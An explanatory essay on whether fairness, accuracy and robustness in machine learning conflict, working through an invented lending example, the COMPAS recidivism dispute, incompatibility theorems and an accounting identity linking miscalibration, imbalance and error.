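# Whether fairness, accuracy and robustness in machine learning trade off or align

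## What fairness, accuracy, robustness and accountability measure

Machine learning makes software from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers feed a program a large set of past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts a model until its predictions fit those cases. Banks use such models to decide on loans, hospitals to help with diagnosis, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The people who build, buy and regulate these systems want predictions that are right, that aren't systematically worse for some social groups than for others, and that hold up when somebody tries to fool the system or when conditions change. They also want somebody to answer for the results.

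Researchers disagree about whether these demands conflict. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) found that the field generally accepts a trade-off between fairness and accuracy as a fact, whichever measures are used. But the choice of measure matters a lot, because the same model can be fair by one and unfair by another, as a small invented example can show.

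### A bank and two groups of applicants

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 600 applicants in A and 300 in B would repay. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. They don't explain why the groups differ. Group B might have lower incomes, possibly because of earlier discrimination. The textbook chapter *Fairness* reports that in the United States, banks once refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, and that in 2019 white families held on average 7.8 times as much wealth as Black families.

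The bank trains a model on its old loans to predict the label, which is the recorded outcome of each loan, "repaid" or "did not repay". The bank approves everyone the model marks as positive, meaning predicted to repay. In each group, the model correctly marks 80% of the people who would repay as positive (the true positive rate) and wrongly marks 20% of the people who would not (the false positive rate).

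| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 480 | 240 |
| Approved, would not repay | 80 | 140 |
| Declined, would repay | 120 | 60 |
| Declined, would not repay | 320 | 560 |
| Total approved | 560 | 380 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 86% | 63% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and it is the same in both groups (480 + 320 in A, 240 + 560 in B). It is a blunt measure, since a bank that rejected every applicant from group B would still make the right decision for 70% of them. Precision is the share of approved people who repay. It differs a lot between the groups, even though the model's error rates are identical, because group B contains 700 people who won't repay, and approving 20% of them produces more bad loans than in group A, alongside fewer good ones.

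A prediction counts as right in these measures when it matches the label. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a US standards agency framework now under revision, defines accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". The accepted values can differ from the true ones when the label is a poor proxy for what people care about.

### Whether the bank's model is fair

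*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two standards of fairness, and the example meets both. Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the true positive rate to be the same. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to.

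It fails demographic parity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of each group, because it approves 56% of A and 38% of B. A rule of thumb in US employment law is that the lower selection rate should be at least four fifths of the higher one. The ratio here is 0.68, so an employer with these numbers would not meet that threshold.

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. A bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and approving the same proportion of the other at random. And a model that made no mistakes would violate it, since it would approve 600 people in A and 300 in B. Defenders of parity can reply to the second objection that if the difference in base rates comes from past injustice, the bank ought to make riskier loans to the disadvantaged group to reduce that difference.

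Parity is also easier to check, because anyone with the approval figures can do it. Equalized odds is harder to check because the bank never finds out what the people it declined would have done, so in real life the 120 and the 60 in the table would be blank. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this practical advantage as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted parity.

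### Scores and calibration

Most models of this kind produce a risk score, such as a 70% chance of repayment, and the bank approves everyone above a threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold, it approves more applicants who would repay and more who would default, so true and false positive rates rise together.

A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. The bank's decisions can be turned into crude scores that fail this test. Of the 940 people it approves across both groups, 720 (77%) would repay, and of the 1,060 it declines, 180 (17%) would. Suppose everyone approved gets a score of 77% and everyone declined gets 17%. These scores are correct for the applicants as a whole, which Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, call global calibration.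 But they are wrong within the groups, because among people with a score of 77%, 86% would repay in group A and 63% in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that a loan officer who notices such a difference has a clear incentive to treat two people from different groups differently even when they have the same score.

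The same paper defines balance, a counterpart of equalized odds for scores. Under balance, people who would repay should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who wouldn't. The crude scores satisfy this, with repayers averaging about 65% in each group. A rule that gives everyone in A a score of 60% and everyone in B a score of 30% is perfectly calibrated within groups, but it can't distinguish between applicants in the same group. It also fails balance, because a reliable borrower in B gets half the score of a reliable borrower in A.

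Mean squared error measures the accuracy of scores. It is the average, over everyone, of the squared difference between a person's score and their outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for not), so zero is perfect. Somebody with a score of 77% adds about 0.05 to the sum if they repay and about 0.59 if they don't, so confident mistakes add the most. The 77%-or-17% scores have an error of 0.16 and the group-average scores 0.23, so the more accurate scores here are the ones that fail calibration within groups.

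### Robustness, security and accountability

All of these figures describe how a model performs on the population the bank tested it on. Robustness is whether that performance holds up elsewhere. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes how robustness is usually divided into two kinds, robustness against deliberate manipulation and robustness against changes that arise on their own.

Manipulation means deliberately making a small change to an input so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) gives the standard method, which is to choose, from all inputs within a small distance of the original, the one that maximises the model's error on the correct answer. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is called clean accuracy, and accuracy under attack is called robust accuracy. If the loan model is right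 about 1,600 of the 2,000 applicants, and an attacker who can shift the stated income by 1% can make 300 of those correct decisions wrong, clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 65%. The main defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on altered inputs.

Distribution shift is a difference between the population a model was trained on and the population it is used on. An attacker can cause one, as *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) notes, but so can bad weather, a new camera or the passage of time. Suppose a recession cuts the number of people in group B who would repay from 300 to 200, and the model's error rates stay the same. The bank now approves 160 good loans and 160 bad ones. Precision in group B has dropped from 63% to 50%, but accuracy is still 80%, so a bank that monitored only accuracy would miss the drop.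 Researchers use separate benchmarks to test robustness to attacks (RobustBench) and to shift (WILDS), so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

Security covers more than resistance to adversarial examples. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, addresses errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks by outsiders in another. The second includes adversarial examples, tampering with training data or ready-made components, and attacks that extract confidential information. The Act already applies in part, and it takes full effect in 2028 according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

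Accountability has no formula. Cresswell describes it as a clear assignment of responsibility for a system's decisions and their outcomes, with legal recourse for people it harms. Equal error rates do not help any one of the 60 people in group B who would have repaid but whom the bank turned down. Accountability would mean that such an applicant can find out how the bank reached its decision and that a particular person or office has to answer for it. NIST adds that accountability presupposes transparency. A transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an opaque one is.

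### The frontier

Every model the bank could use can be judged on two goals, such as accuracy and a small gap between groups. If one model beats another on one goal without losing on the other, the bank can rule out the worse model. The remaining models form the frontier, where any gain on one goal means a loss on the other.

A model inside the frontier, by contrast, can become both more accurate and fairer by some measures. Suppose the bank's data would support a better model, with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15% in both groups. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. Precision rises to 89% in A and 71% in B, which narrows the gap between them. The bank could gain on both goals only because its old model didn't use all the information in the data. By demographic parity, however, the better model is less fair. It approves 570 people in A and 360 in B, which widens the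 gap in approval rates from 18 percentage points to 21.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proved that the frontier depends only on the population, the information about each applicant, the gains and losses from each kind of decision, and the fairness measure, not on the training method. For a broad class of fairness measures, every model on the frontier applies a threshold to the probability of repayment, with a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds may be illegal in the US, where credit law bars lending decisions based on race or sex and is commonly read as barring different models for different groups. A lender under that rule chooses from a smaller set of models, so its frontier can be no better and may be worse.

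Better information can move the frontier. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) studied this in *Algorithm Design* using a stricter comparison, in which one model beats another if it has lower errors for both groups and a smaller gap between them. They found that when the inputs favor one group, for example because medical records are more precise for rich patients than for poor ones, the frontier can include models that make both groups worse off to bring their error rates closer together. Being on the frontier is therefore not a strong reason by itself to choose a model.

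Real models nearly always sit some way inside the fairness-accuracy frontier. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, start from the fact that model builders have only a finite sample of the true population. A lender, for example, sees repayment outcomes for relatively few borrowers, and for fewer in some groups than in others. The paper shows that relying on a finite sample can raise one group's errors and lower the other's, even when the lender's overall loss barely changes.

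### What people mean by "trade-off"

People use the word for three separate questions, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from mixing them up.

One question is whether fairness criteria conflict with each other. The loan model, for example, satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity and calibration within groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and balance can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) compared scenarios in which two groups differ in how likely they are to click on something. Imposing any one criterion also satisfied the others when base rates were equal, but when they were unequal, imposing demographic parity made precision much less equal between the groups.

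*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) defines a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. There is one if, for some limit on unfairness, the highest accuracy among models within the limit is lower than the highest accuracy among all models. Whether this happens depends on the fairness constraint. A perfect model of the loan applicants approves 600 in group A and 300 in group B. Equalized odds doesn't lower its accuracy. Under demographic parity, it might approve 450 from each group, declining 150 people in A who would repay and approving 150 in B who wouldn't. Those 300 mistakes would lower accuracy from 100% to 85%.

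A fairness intervention changes the data, the training or the decision thresholds to narrow a gap between groups, and it can be done well or badly. For example, the bank could reach demographic parity by rejecting, at random, 180 of the applicants it had approved in group A. About 154 of them would have repaid. Accuracy in group A would drop to 67%, and nobody in group B would get an additional loan. Closing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group without helping the other is called levelling down.

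Other changes can improve both fairness and accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, cites work in which researchers did this by collecting more data or correcting for bias in their existing data. These gains are consistent with a proof that the frontier slopes downwards, because a model that starts inside the frontier has room to improve on both goals. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on standard datasets, many fairness interventions mostly swapped one kind of unfairness for another rather than trading accuracy for fairness.

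## The case that some conflict is unavoidable

### The COMPAS dispute

In many US courts, judges see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. One widely used tool is COMPAS, made by Northpointe. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, compared COMPAS scores with whether people later reoffended in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. On the COMPAS scale of 1 to 10, they treated scores of 5 and above as higher risk. A positive here is a person who reoffends, so unlike in the loan example, nobody wants the model to mark them as positive.

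| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to COMPAS's error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, giving low scores to 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black reoffenders.

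Northpointe defended the tool by saying that its precision was similar for both groups. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The company called the unequal error rates a "natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica replied that this was true but left out the defendant's point of view. A judge wants to know how likely someone with a given score is to reoffend, but a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to flag them anyway.

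ProPublica confused the two questions in its reply, giving 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. The correct share is 37% (805 of 2,174), compared with 41% for white defendants. The same table therefore shows that COMPAS did slightly worse for white defendants on the judge's question and much worse for Black defendants on the defendant's question.

### Why the error rates had to differ

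In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed by counting alone that Northpointe could not have equalized the error rates while keeping precision equal.

Take a group with base rate p. The number of people the model correctly marks as positive is the true positive rate × p × the size of the group. The number it wrongly marks as positive is the false positive rate × (1 − p) × the size of the group. Precision fixes how many wrong ones there are for each correct one, namely (1 − precision) / precision. Putting these together gives:

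False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

In group A of the loan example, p / (1 − p) is 600 / 400, or 1.5. The bank makes 80 bad loans and 480 good ones, or one bad loan for every six good ones. The true positive rate is 80%, and 1.5 × 1/6 × 80% = 20%, which matches the group's false positive rate. In group B, the same calculation gives 300/700 × 140/240 × 80% = 20%.

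If the bank wants precision in group B to match the 86% in group A, and wants to keep approving 80% of the people who would repay, the false positive rate in B has to fall to 5.7%, which means 40 bad loans instead of 140. An applicant who would default would then have a 20% chance of getting a loan in group A and about a 6% chance in group B. When precision and the true positive rate are equal across the groups, the false positive rates must differ by a factor of 3.5, because the ratio of repayers to defaulters is 1.5 in group A and 300/700 in group B. No training method can change this, because the training method doesn't appear in the formula.

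For COMPAS, p / (1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. So even if both groups had equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. In the data, it was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants.

Chouldechova looked at what each possible compromise would involve. One is to hold precision for Black defendants at 59%, the level for white defendants, and lower their false positive rate to the white level too. COMPAS would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

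She also calculated how the gap in false positive rates could affect sentences. If a higher-risk score adds time to a sentence, the average difference in sentence between non-reoffenders in the two groups is the added time multiplied by that gap. With the Broward figures, an additional twelve months would mean that Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

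### The same problem in risk scores

A court can't avoid the conflict by using the scores directly either, without drawing a line between low and higher risk. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can't satisfy both calibration within groups and balance unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof is short enough to follow on the loan example.

If scores are calibrated, three of every ten people with a score of 30% repay, and those ten scores also add up to three. The two numbers match at every other score too, so each group's scores must add up to the number of people in it who repay, which is 600 in group A and 300 in group B.

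Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would not. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, which gives two equations:

Group A: 400x + 600y = 600

Group B: 700x + 300y = 300

The first equation simplifies to x = 1.5 × (1 − y) and the second to x = 0.43 × (1 − y). Both hold only if y is 1 and x is 0. Prediction must therefore be perfect, with everyone who would repay scoring 100% and everyone who would not scoring 0%. If the groups had equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and many values of x and y would satisfy them. For instance, the bank could give every applicant the base rate as their score, although that would not help it choose between them.

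The proof makes no reference to software. It applies equally to a judge or a loan officer who puts a probability on each case.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. When the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same across groups, the gap in approval rates is the difference between the two rates multiplied by the difference in base rates. In the loan example that is (80% − 20%) × 30%, or 18 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the groups have equal base rates or the model's true and false positive rates are equal, in which case the model is no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues reached this conclusion in January 2026 and recommended that organisations compare base rates before they rely on parity. A better model has a bigger difference between its true and false positive rates, which is why the more accurate loan model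 had a wider gap in approvals.

### What the constraints cost in Broward County

The conflicts described so far are between fairness criteria. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) asked how much satisfying each criterion would reduce public safety.

They imagined a court that wants to prevent violent crime by people awaiting trial but also counts the harm of detaining them. Suppose the court would accept detaining five people to prevent one violent crime. Detaining someone is then worthwhile whenever their risk of committing such a crime is at least 20%. This calculation doesn't depend on race, so the best rule is to apply the same 20% threshold to everybody.

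Any rule with a different threshold for each group does worse than a single threshold. If the court detains white defendants above a 10% risk and Black defendants above 20%, it will release some Black defendants at 19% while it detains white defendants at 11%. Swapping them would prevent more crime without detaining any more people. But a court that wants equal detention rates or equal false positive rates will nearly always need two thresholds, because the groups' risks are distributed differently.

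To estimate how much each fairness constraint reduces public safety, Corbett-Davies and colleagues took data on 3,377 defendants from ProPublica and trained their own model of violent reoffending, leaving out race. The model ranked defendants by risk slightly better than COMPAS did. They then assumed that the court detains 30% of defendants and compared the safest rule under each constraint with the safest rule overall.

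| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" defendants here are those the single threshold would have released. That threshold, however, detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures are 32% and 14%.

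This tension can arise even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end. Applying a single detention threshold to both groups led to more detentions and a higher false positive rate in that group, because a false positive rate depends on how many people are above the threshold as well as on where the threshold is set.

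The estimates treat every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful, and they leave out long-run effects. They also assume that the court has to detain 30% of defendants, but it could raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community so that mistakes do less damage. The law, however, favours the single threshold. With two thresholds, a court would release a Black defendant and jail an equally risky white one, and US judges would probably apply their strictest standard of review to such a rule.

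The same paper shows, though, that using a single threshold on calibrated scores does not prove fairness. Suppose 20% of each racial group reoffend and the court detains everyone with a risk score above 30%. A malicious designer uses Black defendants' records to give them risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anybody had done this on purpose. But because a designer can discriminate in this way while keeping the scores calibrated, Northpointe's evidence could not settle whether COMPAS was biased.

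### A minimum error rate under demographic parity

Better data could shrink the tradeoff in Broward County, but demographic parity imposes a minimum error that no amount of data can reduce. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a model approves the same share of two groups, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

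In group A, 60% of people would repay. If the bank approves a different share of the group, its error rate there must be at least the difference between the two shares. The same is true of group B, where 30% would repay. If the bank approves the same share of both groups, the two differences add up to at least 30 percentage points, so the average error rate across the groups is at least 15%, however good the data. Approving 450 people from each group, as in the earlier example of a perfect model under parity, gives an average error rate of exactly 15%. Approving 600 from each can also give 15%, with all of the errors in group B.

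The bound gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. If group B made up a tenth of applicants, a bank with perfect information could approve 60% of both groups and misjudge 3% of applicants overall. All of those mistakes would be in group B, where the bank would misjudge 30% of applicants.

The bound is also a lower limit on errors under parity, not an estimate of how many errors parity would add. The bank's original model has a 20% error rate in each group, for a total of 40 points. That total is already above the bound, so the bound alone doesn't show that parity would increase this bank's errors. The bound starts to matter as predictions become more accurate.

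Zhao and Gordon's own experiment illustrates this. They used data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000, which 31% of the men and 11% of the women did. They trained a neural network alongside a second one, which was trained to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation of them, and penalised the first network when those predictions were accurate. A moderate penalty closed most of the gap in positive predictions between men and women, from 18.9 percentage points to 3.2, while raising the overall error rate only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times larger cut the gap by just another 0.4 points and raised the error rate to 20.1%. These results come from one method and one old dataset.

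### Whether the conflict is only a matter of framing

The 2021 critique of trade-off research discussed in the previous section attributes much of the conflict to researchers' decision to pose fairness and accuracy as competing goals. In *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue instead that the conflict comes from differences between groups, such as in income or arrest rates, that exist before anyone writes down an optimisation problem. An accurate model will reproduce those differences, and choosing another definition of success would only change the pattern of disparities. They conclude that machine learning is least useful where fairness interventions are most needed, because the more a designer fixes the outcome in advance, the less there is to learn from data, and a quota would suffice.

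This argument is hard to fault when applied to demographic parity, and Zhao and Gordon's bound quantifies the conflict. But Poe and El Mestari go further, claiming that every fairness metric amounts to similar outcomes for different groups, and that accuracy and fairness can agree only where the groups don't differ to begin with. This is too strong, since a perfect model of the loan applicants satisfies equalized odds and would be acceptable to someone who cares about error rates rather than approval rates.

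### What the results take for granted

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. In Broward County the outcome is a new arrest, but police don't solve most crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders more often in one group than in another, some of the measured difference in base rates comes from policing. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this is less of a worry for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested is close to what victims report.

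*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found an error in how the newsroom had put together its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changed the false positive and true positive rates, but it lowered precision. By Chouldechova's formula, with the same error rates and the lower base rate, overall precision drops from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore largely holds, but a higher-risk score was less informative than either side believed.

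All of this changes what we can infer from equal or unequal rates about how a system treats people, but the algebra still holds for any label, including a bad one.

The theorems also treat what the decision maker knows about each person as fixed. Better information reduces the conflict between calibration and balance. In the two loan equations above, when people who would repay get an average score of 65%, calibration forces the average scores of people who would not repay to differ by 37 percentage points between the groups. When repayers average 90%, the difference is 11 points. Better information does not reduce the conflict with demographic parity in the same way, because the 15% floor applies when information is perfect. Elzayn and Goldin later derived an accounting identity that contains the incompatibility theorems as special cases.

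### Approximate fairness

The assumption that the criteria must hold exactly has drawn the most direct reply. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners seldom ask for such precision. Depending on the use, they might be satisfied if false positive rates differ by 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points.

Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated this point and proved an approximate version of their theorem. If the fairness conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates are close or prediction is nearly perfect, in both cases to within √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). But even a small ε allows a wide margin. An ε of 1% gives a margin of about 0.11. For 2% it is 0.17, so the theorem no longer excludes base rates that differ by 12 percentage points, as they do in the COMPAS data. For 5% it is 0.32, which also allows the 30-point difference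 in the loan example.

A combination that this theorem doesn't exclude may still be impossible. Bell and colleagues therefore mapped out which combinations of rates are arithmetically possible for given base rates and tolerances. They began with equal false positive rates, true positive rates and accuracy, which are easy to satisfy together. The bank's original model does so exactly, with 20%, 80% and 80% in both groups. The problem is harder with precision in place of accuracy. They couldn't find a neat formula for that case, so they explored it by computer and then looked for actual models on five real-world datasets. They report that with a small margin of error, many models meet all three criteria, even when base rates differ moderately. Chouldechova had already found a hint of this when she let precision differ by 5 percentage points, which opened up a sizeable range of error rates for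 Black defendants.

Her formula shows what a 5-point tolerance would mean for COMPAS. Suppose the figures for white defendants stay the same, with a false positive rate of 23%, a true positive rate of 52% and precision of 59%. For Black defendants, a false positive rate of 28%, a true positive rate of 47.5% and precision of 64% would satisfy the formula, and each is within 5 points of the white figure. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall sharply from 45% to 28%, but their true positive rate would also fall, from 72% to 47.5%, so the tool would give low scores to more than half of Black reoffenders. The obvious way to achieve this is to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, which raises the legal problem again.

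Bell and colleagues also found that the criteria can be easier to satisfy together when fewer loans, job interviews or other places are available. An example shows why. Suppose the bank can make only 150 loans and gives 100 to group A and 50 to group B, with 90% of each repaid. Both groups then have a precision of 90% and a true positive rate of 15%. The false positive rates are 2.5% in A (10 of 400) and 0.7% in B (5 of 700), less than two points apart, so the bank easily passes all three tests.

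The ratio between those two false positive rates is still 3.5, as it was when the bank made hundreds of loans. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the ratio depends only on the base rates, so making fewer loans can't change it. Whether the bank passes therefore depends on whether the rule it must follow limits the difference between the groups or the ratio. The four-fifths rule in US employment law, for example, limits a ratio.

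## The case that fairness and accuracy improve together

The incompatibility theorems show that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score must fail calibration within groups or balance, but they don't quantify the failure. In January 2026, Elzayn and Goldin gave an equation relating the total failure to the score's accuracy. A more accurate score has less total unfairness of these two kinds, the only ones the equation covers.

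### Deriving the identity

In the loan example, let Y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 otherwise, let Z be the applicant's score, and let G be 1 if the applicant is in group B and 0 if the applicant is in group A.

The derivation uses covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. When one quantity is group membership, the covariance is the difference between the other quantity's averages in the two groups, multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. Repayment rates are 30% in B and 60% in A, and each group is half of the applicants, so the covariance of Y and G is −0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.075.

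Both kinds of unfairness are covariances too:

- Miscalibration within groups (C) compares people with the same score. It is the covariance of repayment and group at each score, averaged over all applicants.
- Imbalance between groups (I) compares people with the same outcome. It is the covariance of score and group among repayers and among defaulters, again averaged over all applicants.

If a population is divided into slices, the covariance of two variables equals their average covariance within slices plus the covariance between their slice averages. Applying this rule three times gives the identity.

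1. Slice the applicants by score. The part inside the slices is C. The score is globally calibrated, so the average outcome in each slice is the score itself, and the part between slices is just the covariance of Z and G. Therefore Cov(Y, G) = C + Cov(Z, G).
2. Slice by outcome instead. The part of Cov(Z, G) inside the slices is I. The part between them is Var(Y) × d × D, where Var(Y) is the variance of the outcomes, d is the average score of repayers minus that of defaulters, and D is group B's share of repayers minus its share of defaulters.
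3. Slice Cov(Y, G) by outcome as well. Everybody in a slice has the same outcome, so nothing is left inside the slices, and Cov(Y, G) = Var(Y) × D.

Combining the three gives C + I = Var(Y) × (1 − d) × D. For a globally calibrated score, d equals Var(Z) / Var(Y), and the mean squared error equals Var(Y) − Var(Z), because whatever variation in outcomes the score doesn't capture is error. So Var(Y) × (1 − d) is the mean squared error, and

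C + I = mean squared error × D

Group B makes up 300 of the 900 repayers (33%) and 700 of the 1,100 defaulters (64%), so D is −0.30. With a mean squared error of 0.15, the total is −0.045. Cutting the error to 0.10 shrinks the total to −0.030. C and I can both be zero only if the error or D is zero, which is Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

Here is the calculation for four ways of scoring the same applicants. Models that only approve or decline have just two possible scores, like the 77% and 17% used earlier for the bank's original model.

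| Scores | Mean squared error | Miscalibration (C) | Imbalance (I) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's original model | 0.159 | −0.048 | 0 | −0.048 |
| Better model (85% true positive rate, 15% false positive rate) | 0.127 | −0.038 | 0 | −0.038 |
| Everyone gets their group's base rate | 0.225 | 0 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Perfect information, but 450 approved from each group | 0.127 | −0.075 | +0.036 | −0.039 |

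The base-rate scores are perfectly calibrated within groups, so all of their unfairness is imbalance. Because the scores are so inaccurate, their total unfairness is 40% higher than that of the bank's original model. Moving from the original model to the better one reduces total unfairness without increasing miscalibration or imbalance. This is the best theoretical argument that fairness and accuracy improve together.

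### What fairness interventions do to the total

Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, which cover census incomes, German credit applicants and the customers of a Portuguese bank. They trained four kinds of model on a growing number of features. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell almost exactly as predicted. The equation is a theorem, so this was expected, but the results show that it is useful even with real samples and approximate calibration.

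Their second experiment is more informative, because the identity doesn't determine how much accuracy a fairness intervention will lose. They ran methods from two widely used software libraries. Some reweight the training data, some constrain training, and some adjust the finished predictions. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to make the model less accurate, so total unfairness went up.

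The same thing happened when they penalised a regression model directly for imbalance. A heavier penalty reduced imbalance but increased both miscalibration and the total. On COMPAS, narrowing the gap in scores among people who reoffended shifted the gap among people who did not, until that gap reversed.

### What the identity leaves out

The total is a net figure, so a positive term can cancel a negative one. Elzayn and Goldin say that they are describing the arithmetic, not claiming that such offsets are ethically acceptable. The last row of the table shows that the total can be misleading. That row's total is nearly the same as the better model's, but adding the two components without their signs gives 0.111 instead of 0.038.

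Even terms with the same sign can favour different groups. In the loan example, negative miscalibration means applicants from B repay less often than applicants from A with the same score, so the score favours B. Negative imbalance means reliable borrowers in B get lower scores than reliable borrowers in A, which disadvantages B. The sum therefore does not measure how badly the system treats B, and a regulator who cares about one of these problems would have to examine it separately.

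The identity also requires global calibration. Suppose the bank gave every applicant a 90% chance of repaying. The mean squared error would be 0.45, so the identity would put the sum of miscalibration and imbalance at −0.136, but the actual sum would be −0.075. A developer can usually recalibrate a score on past data, but the score may not stay calibrated if the distribution shifts.

The biggest omission is demographic parity. The better loan model has a smaller total than the original, but a wider gap in approval rates. Step 1 of the derivation explains why this tends to happen. The base rates fix Cov(Y, G) at −0.075, so the part that isn't miscalibration must appear as a difference between the groups' average scores. The two groups can have the same average score only if all of the −0.075 becomes miscalibration, as in the last row of the table. Removing miscalibration therefore makes the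 problem worse for somebody who wants equal approval rates.

The link between fairness and accuracy is also weaker when the outcome isn't a yes or a no. Suppose the bank predicts what fraction of a loan each applicant will repay, and these fractions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The bank can tell only whether an applicant will repay more than half, so it gives scores of 25% or 75%. Group B makes up 90% of the people below half and 10% of those above, and within each half the groups have the same distribution of repayments. These scores are calibrated within groups and balanced at every outcome, even though the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect. With outcomes like this, a gain in accuracy can leave the total unchanged or even increase it.

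### Closing gaps with better data

The identity doesn't say how to make a model more accurate, or whether the group with more errors will benefit. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, approached this by dividing each group's error rate into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Two applicants may have identical files, and one repays while the other doesn't.
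- Bias, in the statistical sense, is error from a type of model that is too rigid for the real pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.
- Variance is error from the accident of which cases ended up in the training data. It is usually larger when there are few of them.

The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. A more flexible model can reduce a gap that comes from bias, and more training cases can reduce one that comes from variance. Only new information about each person can reduce noise.

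Suppose noise alone produces errors for 10% of group A and 15% of group B. A model with these error rates is as accurate as the inputs allow, and it has a gap of 5 points. The bank can't get group B below 15% without learning something new about its applicants, so the only other way to close the gap is to make more mistakes in group A. Chen and colleagues proved this in general and concluded that most fairness interventions exchange a difference in noise for a difference in bias or variance. They thought this made sense only if the model was already close to the best possible and nobody could measure anything more.

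One study used census records to train models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap between men and women in false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) by 40%. Imposing a fairness constraint on the small dataset would have reduced accuracy to fix a problem that more data could partly solve.

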